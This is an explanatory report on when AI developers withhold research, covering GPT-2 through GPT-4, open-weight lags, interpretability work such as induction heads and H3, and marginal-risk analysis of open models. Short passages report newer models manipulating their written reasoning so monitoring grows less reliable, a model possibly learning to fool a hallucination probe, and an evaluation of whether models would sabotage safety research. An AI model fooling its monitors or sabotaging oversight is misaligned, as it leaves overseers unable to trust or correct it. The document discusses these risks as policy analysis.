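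Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or the research on scale behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI did delay publishing GPT-3 by about four months, and DeepMind delayed Gopher by about nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but he did not calculate by how much. His figures come from a few cases and his own judgement, and he calls many of them highly uncertain. Still, his range fits the history of reasoning training, in which developers were silent for about fourteen months before o1 and others took four months to follow it.

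### The gap between open and closed models

Models with downloadable weights offer a more regular check on how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days each major open-weight model trails the first public proprietary model to score at least as high on a combined index of tests. R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, counting from the launch of o1-preview. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day that no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

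Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The difference is probably because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The same analysis found the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

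These figures describe whole models, so they include the effects of chips and data as well as methods. They still put a rough upper limit on the lead that secret methods provide. If open developers with less compute can match a closed model within three to ten months, the closed company's methods are unlikely to have given it a longer lead over them, unless the open developers matched it by copying its outputs.

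All these comparisons count from the date a company releases its model. By that measure R1 was four months behind, but it came about a year and a half after OpenAI's first results. Raschka notes that laboratories may likewise have reached the current scores earlier with private models. Companies such as Anthropic now keep some of their strongest systems internal, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably longer than three months, and outsiders cannot measure it.

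### What a company gains by withholding a method

OpenAI's silence delayed its competitors without slowing its own work. While they worked out how to build a first reasoning model, OpenAI improved its own and released o3 in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview. OpenAI had the early period to itself, when progress is often fast because, as McGrew explains, a new technique can draw on unused compute and data.

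Secrecy probably hurt OpenAI as well. Once DeepSeek had published, outside researchers could test and improve the method, and OpenAI could read what they found. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). The release also sped up OpenAI more directly. Sam Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new rival and promised to bring some releases forward (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). Publication therefore accelerated the leader as well as the followers, which is the best argument for withholding a method even when its developer keeps using it.

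The ethics statement in DeepSeek's R1 paper warns that people could trick the model into writing dangerous plans, that better reasoning would make those plans more workable, and that anyone with the weights could train away its safeguards. These are all misuse hazards. The statement does not discuss whether publishing the training method would speed up other laboratories.

To slow the frontier, a developer would have to avoid using the method as well as publishing it. If OpenAI had done that in 2023, reasoning models would not have appeared until another company found the method. No competitor had shown a reasoning model fourteen months later, so the delay might have been longer than a year, although a company with private results could have released one sooner. OpenAI would have given up its lead, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude. It would also have given up a way to check models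 for safety, because developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing.

### A few months at a critical time

A delay of three or four months could matter even for a hazard that unfolds over years, because it may come when time is most valuable. Amodei places that moment just before models reach critical abilities, and Pachocki thinks it is near. He expects AI systems increasingly to drive their own development in the next few years and describes the present as a "narrow window" for using the best models to secure critical systems.

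A wider lead can also make the race less intense. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues compare a field with a few careful leaders to one with 20 laboratories within three months of the front. In the crowded field, every laboratory feels more pressure to cut back on safety, and the least careful one is more likely to be first. They add that a laboratory can publish a method later but cannot take it back, which favours waiting when the effects are uncertain. Their argument assumes that the leaders are more careful than those behind, and they acknowledge that secrecy could be harmful otherwise.

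The lead helps only if the company uses some of it to slow down. A company three months ahead of open-weight models could pause for up to three months before they caught up, but its closest competitors are other closed companies, which would catch up sooner. If it keeps training at full speed, it keeps its lead, but safety researchers get no extra time before the next, more capable model.

OpenAI made real use of its early access to reasoning models, but its record is mixed. Pachocki says the company saw the value of monitoring written reasoning while developing the first of these models, and has since tried not to train the reasoning to look good. But he also reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He does not say that OpenAI slowed the development of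 reasoning models in 2023 to prepare for that decline.

His proposals in 2026 mostly concern what developers do with their methods, rather than what they publish. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Such a slowdown would first affect the company with the best secret methods.

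## Interpretability findings and the limits of sharing with trusted people

Researchers who only want to make AI safer can still speed up its development, as critics of RLHF complained, and they may not know in advance which findings will do so. In March 2022 Anthropic published a safety study of how language models copy patterns in text. Within a year other researchers had used it to help design competitors to the transformer, and people in AI safety were arguing about whether to share such findings only with people they trusted.

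### How a model repeats what it has read

The study belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hoped that understanding these computations would help researchers fix safety problems and anticipate new ones in stronger models.

A transformer contains many *attention heads*, components that let each word draw on information from earlier words. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. Two heads in different layers work together:

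1. The earlier head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. The later head starts from the final "cat" and searches for a word that followed "cat" before. It finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The later head is called an *induction head*. It applies a general rule, so it works even on random sequences that were not in the model's training data.

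Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might explain most of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which lets people teach it a task with a few examples in a prompt. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that the heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they called the evidence for their broader claim preliminary and indirect.

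### What H3 and Hyena borrowed

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *State space models* avoid this by updating a fixed-size summary at each word, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small puzzles to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

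In the induction head puzzle, a special marker appears in a sequence of letters, and when it appears again the model must output the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must output "2". The researchers trained tiny two-layer models on each puzzle. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space designs, and H3 was the new one.

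| | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Induction head** | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| **Associative recall** | 25% | 86% | 78% | 99.8% | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the older designs could not reliably store what followed a particular event or compare words across a sequence, so they built H3 to do both. One part of H3 shifts the sequence by one step so the model can process each word with the one before it. Another stores a value for the rest of the text. Multiplications between these parts and the input control what H3 stores and when it uses it.

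Fu and colleagues took the idea for the induction head puzzle from Anthropic's study, along with the argument that such puzzles test the ability behind most in-context learning and the outline of an appendix that shows how two attention layers solve associative recall. They credited associative recall to a 2016 paper, and H3's mathematics came from earlier state space models and a form of attention that needs less computation. So the study mainly helped them diagnose what the older designs lacked, although H3's one-step shift does the same job as the earlier of the two attention heads Anthropic described.

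Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and made the puzzles harder. On associative recall over 30,000 words or symbols, their Hyena design scored 100% and a transformer scored 32.4%. They found that the designs that did best on the puzzles also predicted ordinary text best. Anyone designing an architecture can therefore use tiny models to learn in advance which designs are worth an expensive training run.

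### How much the new designs mattered

With 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer while using about 20% less computation in training. That is a compute multiplier of 1.25. If it had held for the largest models and every developer had adopted it, frontier progress would have moved forward by

ln(1.25) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.082 years, or about 30 days.

Nobody showed that it held at that scale. Hyena's language tests used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the H3 models that beat transformers kept two layers of attention. A pure H3 model averaged 40.4% on a set of language tests, compared with 50.8% for a transformer of the same size.

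The work did influence a later design, however. Tri Dao, who had worked on both designs, later created Mamba with Albert Gu. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used the induction head puzzle to explain what earlier state space models lacked, and based part of the new design on H3. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. Researchers still use the puzzle. *Geometric SSM* (2025) includes a harder version in which the marker is several symbols in a row.

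Some large models have since combined Mamba with attention. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one such hybrid. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* puts it at 550 billion parameters and ranked it in June as the highest-scoring American open-weight model. The Decoder reports that its Mamba layers use a constant amount of memory regardless of text length, and that IBM and Mistral have tested similar hybrids.

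Anthropic's study deserves only a small part of the credit for this. State space researchers were already trying to catch up with attention, and associative recall had existed since 2016, so they could probably have found H3's weaknesses and remedies without the study. It probably saved them some searching.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal

H3 worried people in AI safety and prompted a discussion between Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. Their 2023 essay, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, describes three ways in which interpretability can speed up AI. A finding can directly improve a model, give capability researchers an idea, or provide tools that let them test ideas faster. At the time, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of few examples beyond two capability papers that had taken the induction head study as a core motivation. But they suspected that interpretability had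 helped capabilities so little because it was not yet good enough to help anyone much, and that its value for safety and for capabilities would rise together.

They also expected a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm. A team that has published five minor results safely has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

Hobbhahn and Chan saw no general answer, so they proposed "differential publishing". A team would first send a finding with high potential to advance capabilities to a small circle of people it trusts to keep it confidential. A less risky finding could go on a forum whose readers mostly care about safety, and a safe one could go into a public preprint or conference paper. They thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest, methods for detecting a particular property were less risky, and further examples of a known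 mechanism were nearly harmless.

The essay includes opinions from Nate Soares and Stephen Casper. Soares wrote that, if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community that shared results freely among its members, kept them from outsiders and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Casper thought that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that those who do it should have no financial stake in the outcome.

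### The case against secrecy

Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the induction head study, says it is one of the findings whose direct effect on capabilities concerns him. He still opposes secrecy because he thinks AI safety needs interpretability to become a large and thriving field.

The best argument on his side starts from the relative sizes of the safety and capability fields. In an essay on acceleration, Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that about one in 100 AI papers in 2021 concerned safety. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, and a published finding saves each field ten researcher-years of work. Safety research then moves ahead by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, while capability research moves ahead by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Keeping the finding secret would therefore delay safety research far more than capability research.

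This calculation assumes that a finding saves a fixed amount of work. If the finding is a tool that saves every user 1% of their time, both fields speed up by 1% and publication gives safety no relative advantage. An explanation of one mechanism probably saves a fixed amount of work, while a better training method saves each user a percentage of their time. Publication therefore looks safest for the findings that Hobbhahn and Chan already considered low-risk.

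Secrecy also makes tools worse. A reader discussing the essay quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to the software libraries that AI researchers use. Those libraries improved because thousands of people used them, complained and contributed small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so.

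Soares's own organisation, MIRI, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes a later admission from inside MIRI that it had been "overly cautious with infosec". According to the admission, staff had feared that their way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI, but they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. The essay adds that the people who build powerful systems cannot use safety research that is hidden from them.

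A reader of that essay defended waiting in some cases. The reader argued that if an idea is true and important for building advanced AI, somebody else will eventually publish it, and safety researchers can then discuss it openly without having sped anything up. This works when the safety research that depends on the idea can wait, but a late start may leave too little time for research whose steps mostly have to be done in sequence.

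For most interpretability findings, the case against secrecy is stronger than the case for it. Even the induction head study, which safety researchers cite as a warning, did little to speed up AI. A future finding may be much more powerful, and restricting it would be worthwhile if a restriction could work.

### Why vetting does not contain a training method

Suppose an interpretability team discovers a way to cut the cost of training any large model by 20%. It shares the method only with trusted people, after checking each recipient's identity, employer and purpose, as IBBIS does for the toxin data. A researcher at a leading AI company passes every check. She is who she says she is, she wants to build useful products, and neither she nor the team means any harm.

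The team could refuse to share findings with anyone who works for a company that trains frontier models, but those companies employ many of the people best able to test a safety finding on strong models. A reader of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a discussion of H3, suggested giving some sensitive findings only to the companies' safety teams and a few outsiders, who would not pass them on to anyone who might use them to advance capabilities. Readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's essay disagreed about whether a safety team can be that separate from the rest of its company. One thought that Anthropic's interpretability researchers did not aim to advance capabilities. Another preferred to judge the whole company's intentions, and suspected that colleagues' enthusiasm for capabilities influenced the team's work.

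If every recipient is honest and nobody leaks anything, sharing the toxin data works as intended, since recipients use the sequences to improve screening. The AI company also uses the training method as it said it would, to train a better model, but this makes a capability arrive about a month early. Stricter checks on honesty cannot prevent this harm, because honest use causes it.

A shorter list of recipients does not help much either. If the team tells only the three leading developers, the frontier still advances by the full 30 days, because those companies set it. By contrast, if only 100 vetted biologists can see the toxin data, nearly everyone who might misuse it has no access to it.

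The team might ask recipients to promise not to use the method. But outsiders cannot tell from a finished model how its developer trained it, so a company could break the promise unnoticed. A researcher could also break it unintentionally, because once she knows that an approach works, she is more likely to recommend experiments that lead to it. A company that lets partners use a model on its own servers can later cut off their access, but the team cannot withdraw the method after sharing it.

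Hobbhahn and Räuker add that findings shared only among careful organisations may still leak. They also say that a better result creates an idea hazard, as the announcement of o1 did.

### Goodfire's decision to publish

Goodfire, an interpretability company, faced a choice of this kind in 2026. In February, its *Intentional Design* set out a plan to use interpretability to guide what a model learns during training, as part of an effort to make AI systems share human values. Six days later, Goodfire published a first method, which reduces *hallucinations*, false statements that models present as fact.

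The method uses a *probe*, a small detector trained to recognise hallucinations from a model's internal activity. The probe steers the model while it answers and supplies rewards for further reinforcement learning. The danger is that the model could learn to fool the probe and go on making things up. That would damage a safety tool as well as the model, which is why Hobbhahn and Chan warned against publishing every test for deception. Goodfire keeps the probe frozen during training and reports that this avoided the problem, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, Web Directions' outline of an interview with the company's researchers.

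A model that makes fewer false statements is safer and more valuable, and a developer might use the same technique to strengthen any ability that a probe can detect. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the researchers, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, accepted that such methods were immature and probably should not yet be used on frontier models. They argued that AI was advancing too fast to leave any possible path to safety unexplored.

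Publishing was reasonable because outside researchers can now check whether models learn to fool the probe in other settings, and because telling only trusted developers would have given the method to the companies most likely to use it too early. But anyone who reads about the method can ignore the researchers' warning.

The interview outline lists "selective research publication" as part of how Goodfire balances business growth with its public mission. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that larger companies may similarly hold back safety research that also improves capabilities, because publishing it would help their competitors. A reader of that post gave the example of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check.

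### Where selective sharing still works

Selective sharing can work if the recipients do not train frontier models, or if someone can check what they do with the finding.

Evaluators and governments are the clearest case. AISI, the British government's institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.7, as Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. AISI does not build competing models, so Anthropic could give it access without helping a rival. A safety team could also tell AISI that a common monitoring method fails, and AISI could test other companies' models for the same weakness. Findings shared this way could still reach AI companies, because evaluators sometimes leave to work for them, and a government that wants its own country's companies to win might pass on a training method.

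Theorists who work without large computers are also fairly safe recipients. A mathematician can check a theory of how networks learn for errors, but she cannot use it to train a frontier model. She could still talk to people who can, and she may need publications for her career, as Hobbhahn and Chan point out. A small group of theorists would be easier to keep together if they had a publication date than if they expected permanent secrecy.

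Developers could receive a finding under binding limits on its use. Google and Microsoft accepted such a limit for Mythos Preview, but that was a tool Anthropic shared with them. Sharing a training method this way would require a contract or law that lets inspectors examine the recipients' training code and records. The outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could do these inspections if they had access to the code and records.

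A limit on the compute used in training runs would not be enough, because a method that cuts the compute needed to train a given model by 20% would let developers build more capable models within the limit. The limit would have to account for the gain from the method, or apply to the capabilities of the finished model.

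## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: how the two reasons became mixed in public debate

Outsiders can't judge whether a restriction suits a hazard unless the developer names the hazard. OpenAI did so clearly when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. When it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it gave "safety" as one of two reasons but didn't say what kind of danger it meant. In debates about open-weight models, people still often answer a concern about misuse with a point about the pace of AI development, or the reverse.

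### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. It had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and could often continue a given opening coherently for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore released a version about 8% of the full size, a technical paper and code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

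OpenAI's worry here was misuse. It mentioned the speed of AI progress as something that restrictions would reduce, writing that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". The paper described how the model worked, and the announcement added that the team expected more computing power and data to improve it further. That information gave competing laboratories most of what they needed but was of little use to spammers.

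In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions as it learned more.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | 124 million | OpenAI feared misuse of anything larger |
| **May** | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable, in OpenAI's judgement |
| **August** | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
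| **November** | 1.5 billion | Other developers had released larger models |

Between release stages, four research institutions studied the full model under a legal agreement. Cornell University tested how convincing the model's text was. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Readers rated the full model's credibility 6.91 out of 10 and the August version's 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

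OpenAI reported in August that several organisations had built systems able to train a model of GPT-2's full size, but that nobody had yet released one publicly. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also held back their own large models. So for at least six months, a spammer without the skill to train a language model could not download one as strong as GPT-2. Withholding barely delayed skilled laboratories, however, and by August Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

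When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the full model was safe, because the public had only had access to the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its best detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which it considered too low a rate to rely on alone. No defence had removed the danger by then, but other developers' models had made withholding nearly pointless.

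Critics doubted the decision from the start. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a media strategy to create hype. The argument resumed in March 2025, when Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that he objected to a new OpenAI post on safety because it leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is seldom available when a new kind of model is first released, so his objection matters most at that stage, when caution has the fewest drawbacks.

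A staged release can also fail. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online in 2022 before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the online launch.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* included many results, such as a score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the make-up of its data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

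The phrase "safety implications" could refer to either misuse or acceleration. A training recipe is of little use to a criminal, who would want the finished model, and OpenAI was already selling access to that with safeguards. Another AI company could use the recipe to train an equally capable model sooner. The phrase makes good sense as a worry about acceleration, but OpenAI did not say it meant that.

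Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another author of the GPT-2 announcement, said the secrecy around GPT-4 was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*). The Verge quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", in an interview reproduced on downes.ca. He expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became capable of serious harm.

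The report also published a finding that would help competitors. OpenAI had trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results and used it to predict how well GPT-4 would predict text. The curve was

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models. Those models had used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was highly accurate. A company hesitating over an enormous training run could learn from this that cheap tests would tell it roughly what the money would buy. OpenAI did not publish the constants, but the success of the method was itself an idea hazard, and a developer concerned mainly with speed would have had reason to keep it quiet.

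### The acceleration forecast

The system card, a long account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI attached to the report, had a separate section called "Acceleration". There OpenAI said it feared that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring advanced AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk", a somewhat broader idea than an acceleration hazard because it includes careless behaviour as well as speed. This fear was one reason the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model before launching it.

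OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, the communications strategy and how OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

OpenAI did not publish the size of either effect, and it launched GPT-4 without the extra delay. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from how people used the model. By the same rough arithmetic as for Claude's delay, if the launch made the whole field's progress 5 to 20% faster, waiting six months would have postponed advanced AI by about 9 to 37 days. The true figure was probably at or below the lower end, because ChatGPT had already started the rush.

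OpenAI had learned from recent launches that a low-key announcement does little to limit acceleration when anyone can easily try a new ability, as they could with ChatGPT. A second study, on international stability, found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental.

This section concerned when and how to launch the model. OpenAI did not argue there that withholding the training method would slow AI, although doing so probably slowed it a little. OpenAI therefore stated its worry about speed clearly in one part of the technical report, but in another part it cited safety without explanation, alongside a commercial reason. Readers could take "safety" to mean protection from criminals or a slower race, or they could see it as an excuse.

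### Telling the reasons apart

Developers now had three reasons for secrecy: misuse, acceleration, and competition. Secrecy is the usual response to the last of these, which Bostrom called a competitiveness hazard. A developer's announcement may mention any of the three, so its conduct is better evidence of why it withheld its findings.

| | Misuse | Acceleration | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
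| **Who still gets the details?** | Defenders and vetted researchers, even at rival companies | Evaluators and regulators, but nobody who trains frontier models | Staff and business partners |
| **Does the developer use the method itself?** | Yes, with safeguards on what it sells | Sparingly or not at all | Yes, as fast as it can |
| **When does the secrecy end?** | When a defence works, or attackers can get the same thing elsewhere | When safeguards are ready, or others have the method | When it stops being profitable |

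The second sign is the most useful for telling a worry about acceleration from a competitive motive, because only a company worried about speed has a reason to hold itself back as well as its rivals. Publicity is also useful evidence, since a company that fears a race would avoid boasting about its results.

These signs show which reason is enough to explain a decision, but they cannot rule out the other reasons, and a company may well have all three.

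OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 fits the misuse reason. OpenAI gave the full model to researchers who studied disinformation, extremism, bias and detection. It kept scaling up the same method and in 2020 described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. It ended the restriction on GPT-2 once others had released larger models. The publicity that Lipton disliked fits a commercial motive better, but OpenAI could have had that publicity without giving away the full model nine months later.

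The secrecy around GPT-4 mostly fits a competitive motive. OpenAI immediately sold the model to subscribers and businesses. Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Kahn that the company had refined GPT-4 partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users, which its rivals did not have. The GPT-4 Technical Report set no condition for ending the secrecy. People can now download much better models than GPT-4, so neither misuse nor acceleration would justify hiding its details today.

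Two facts suggest that safety was also a reason. OpenAI planned to share further technical details with outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It also waited six months before releasing GPT-4, although it used that time partly to improve the product. Lowe said the work made GPT-4 both safer and easier to use. OpenAI later gave a similar mixture of commercial and safety reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning.

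Few companies have acted as the acceleration column predicts. Anthropic's refusal to release Claude in 2022 is one example, and the training delay that Amodei disclosed in November 2026 may be another (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In a 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said it generally wanted to share research but first reviewed "the potential risks for abuse". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting. The new rules made it especially hard to publish work that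 revealed commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

All three signs suggest that competition was the reason for the embargo. Google's own teams kept the techniques while the company pushed to improve and sell its Gemini models. The embargo lasted a fixed time whether or not anything had become safer. Someone worried about misuse would also treat the two kinds of paper differently, because a paper on a product's weaknesses might need a delay until Google had repaired them, but a paper on a better training method would not.

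The embargo may still have slowed other laboratories slightly, whatever its purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that Google's papers supply a tenth of the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Other laboratories would then always lack the most recent six months of that work, which would leave them behind by

0.5 × 0.1 × ln(3) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.02 years, or about a week.

Independent discovery would shrink the gap further. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported the opposite complaint, that the limits would stifle innovation. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would see losing a week of innovation as a small benefit. But the embargo does not slow Google, so it does not slow the frontier when Google is ahead.

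It may also have leaked through departing staff, since a researcher who joins a rival can use what she knows without waiting for the embargo to end. Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, found that in spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost, but in summer 2026 it hired only about 2. Of those who left in the latest year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to people who want to do open science, though Nolan's sources also mentioned higher pay elsewhere and low morale.

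### What marginal risk measures

Open-weight models brought misuse and acceleration into the same argument. Releasing weights can give a criminal a tool that no one can take back. It can also help other developers move faster, since they can study the model, build on it and train their own models on its answers. Much of the debate since 2024 has concerned misuse.

The debate's most useful idea is *marginal risk*, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines as the extra risk of intentional misuse that a release adds, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper proposes six steps for assessing this risk and works through two examples.

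| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| **Identify the threat** | Hackers, from individuals to governments | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| **Risk without open models** | Automated tools already find flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already make such images |
| **Defences without open models** | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
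| **Evidence of added risk** | No known successful attacks of this kind | Real victims, and models that users can tune to depict one person |
| **Ease of new defences** | Defenders can use the same models on their own systems | Hard, because many models run on a phone or laptop |
| **Main assumption** | Defenders keep better tools and use them | People go on misusing models already released |
| **Added risk in early 2024** | Low | Considerable |

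Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of this analysis. Many showed that an open model could do something harmful but did not test whether people could already do it just as easily without the model. This criticism is fair, because a model that repeats what a public encyclopaedia says about a virus adds little danger, however alarming the answer looks.

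The method can understate the combined risk of a series of releases. If each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, each release looks nearly harmless compared with what is already available, but ten of them add ten points. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing the risk with what it would be if developers had stopped releasing stronger models.

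Even a perfect assessment of marginal risk would not address the worry about speed. Kapoor and colleagues applied the term only to intentional misuse, setting aside scenarios in which AI itself takes control, and they listed faster science and more innovation among the benefits of openness. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly could accept every entry in the table and still object to a release, because that person fears some of the effects the researchers count as benefits. The researchers warn that their framework alone cannot settle release decisions, since it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

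People also make the opposite mistake of treating evidence of acceleration as evidence of misuse. If a company publishes a better way to train reasoning models, other laboratories may advance sooner, but that doesn't show whether the paper would help a criminal do more harm. An image model that people use to humiliate their classmates does real damage but almost nothing to speed up frontier AI. Evidence of one hazard is therefore weak evidence of the other, and a model's critics cannot use a general fear of fast progress to make up for missing evidence about attackers.

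### The case for open weights

Besides arguing that the danger is small, people who favour open weights object to leaving control with one developer. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say and do, and can later change those decisions. Open models let other people make those choices. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, from December 2026, makes the related argument that activists need tools an authoritarian government cannot take away.

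Open models also help research, including safety research. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings. If a company retires the version of a closed model that scientists tested, nobody can repeat the experiment. Companies' safeguards also block some legitimate work, such as simulating abusive speech to study it.

Open models are practical for hospitals and banks, which can run them without sending private data to an AI company. Users can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect. Kapoor and colleagues add that it is risky for everyone to rely on one model, and compare this to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which exposed a vast number of computers at once because so many used the same makers' chips.

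The industry made this case to the US government in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories recall how open-source software came to support much of the internet. They also argue that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since outsiders can break into them and customers can misuse them. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories and noted that OpenAI joined later.

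That last point is a good answer to a worry about misuse, as is the fact that outside scrutiny can reveal faults a developer missed. Neither concerns the speed of progress. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who shared the letter, wrote that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who wants slower progress could quote the same words as an objection. The arguments about power and freedom are reasons to accept some misuse or some acceleration, and a person could reasonably find them decisive.

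Supporters of open models also admit some limits. Developers of open models usually lack the user feedback that helps improve closed models. Weights without the training data let researchers answer only some scientific questions. And open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make advanced chips.

### What changed by 2026

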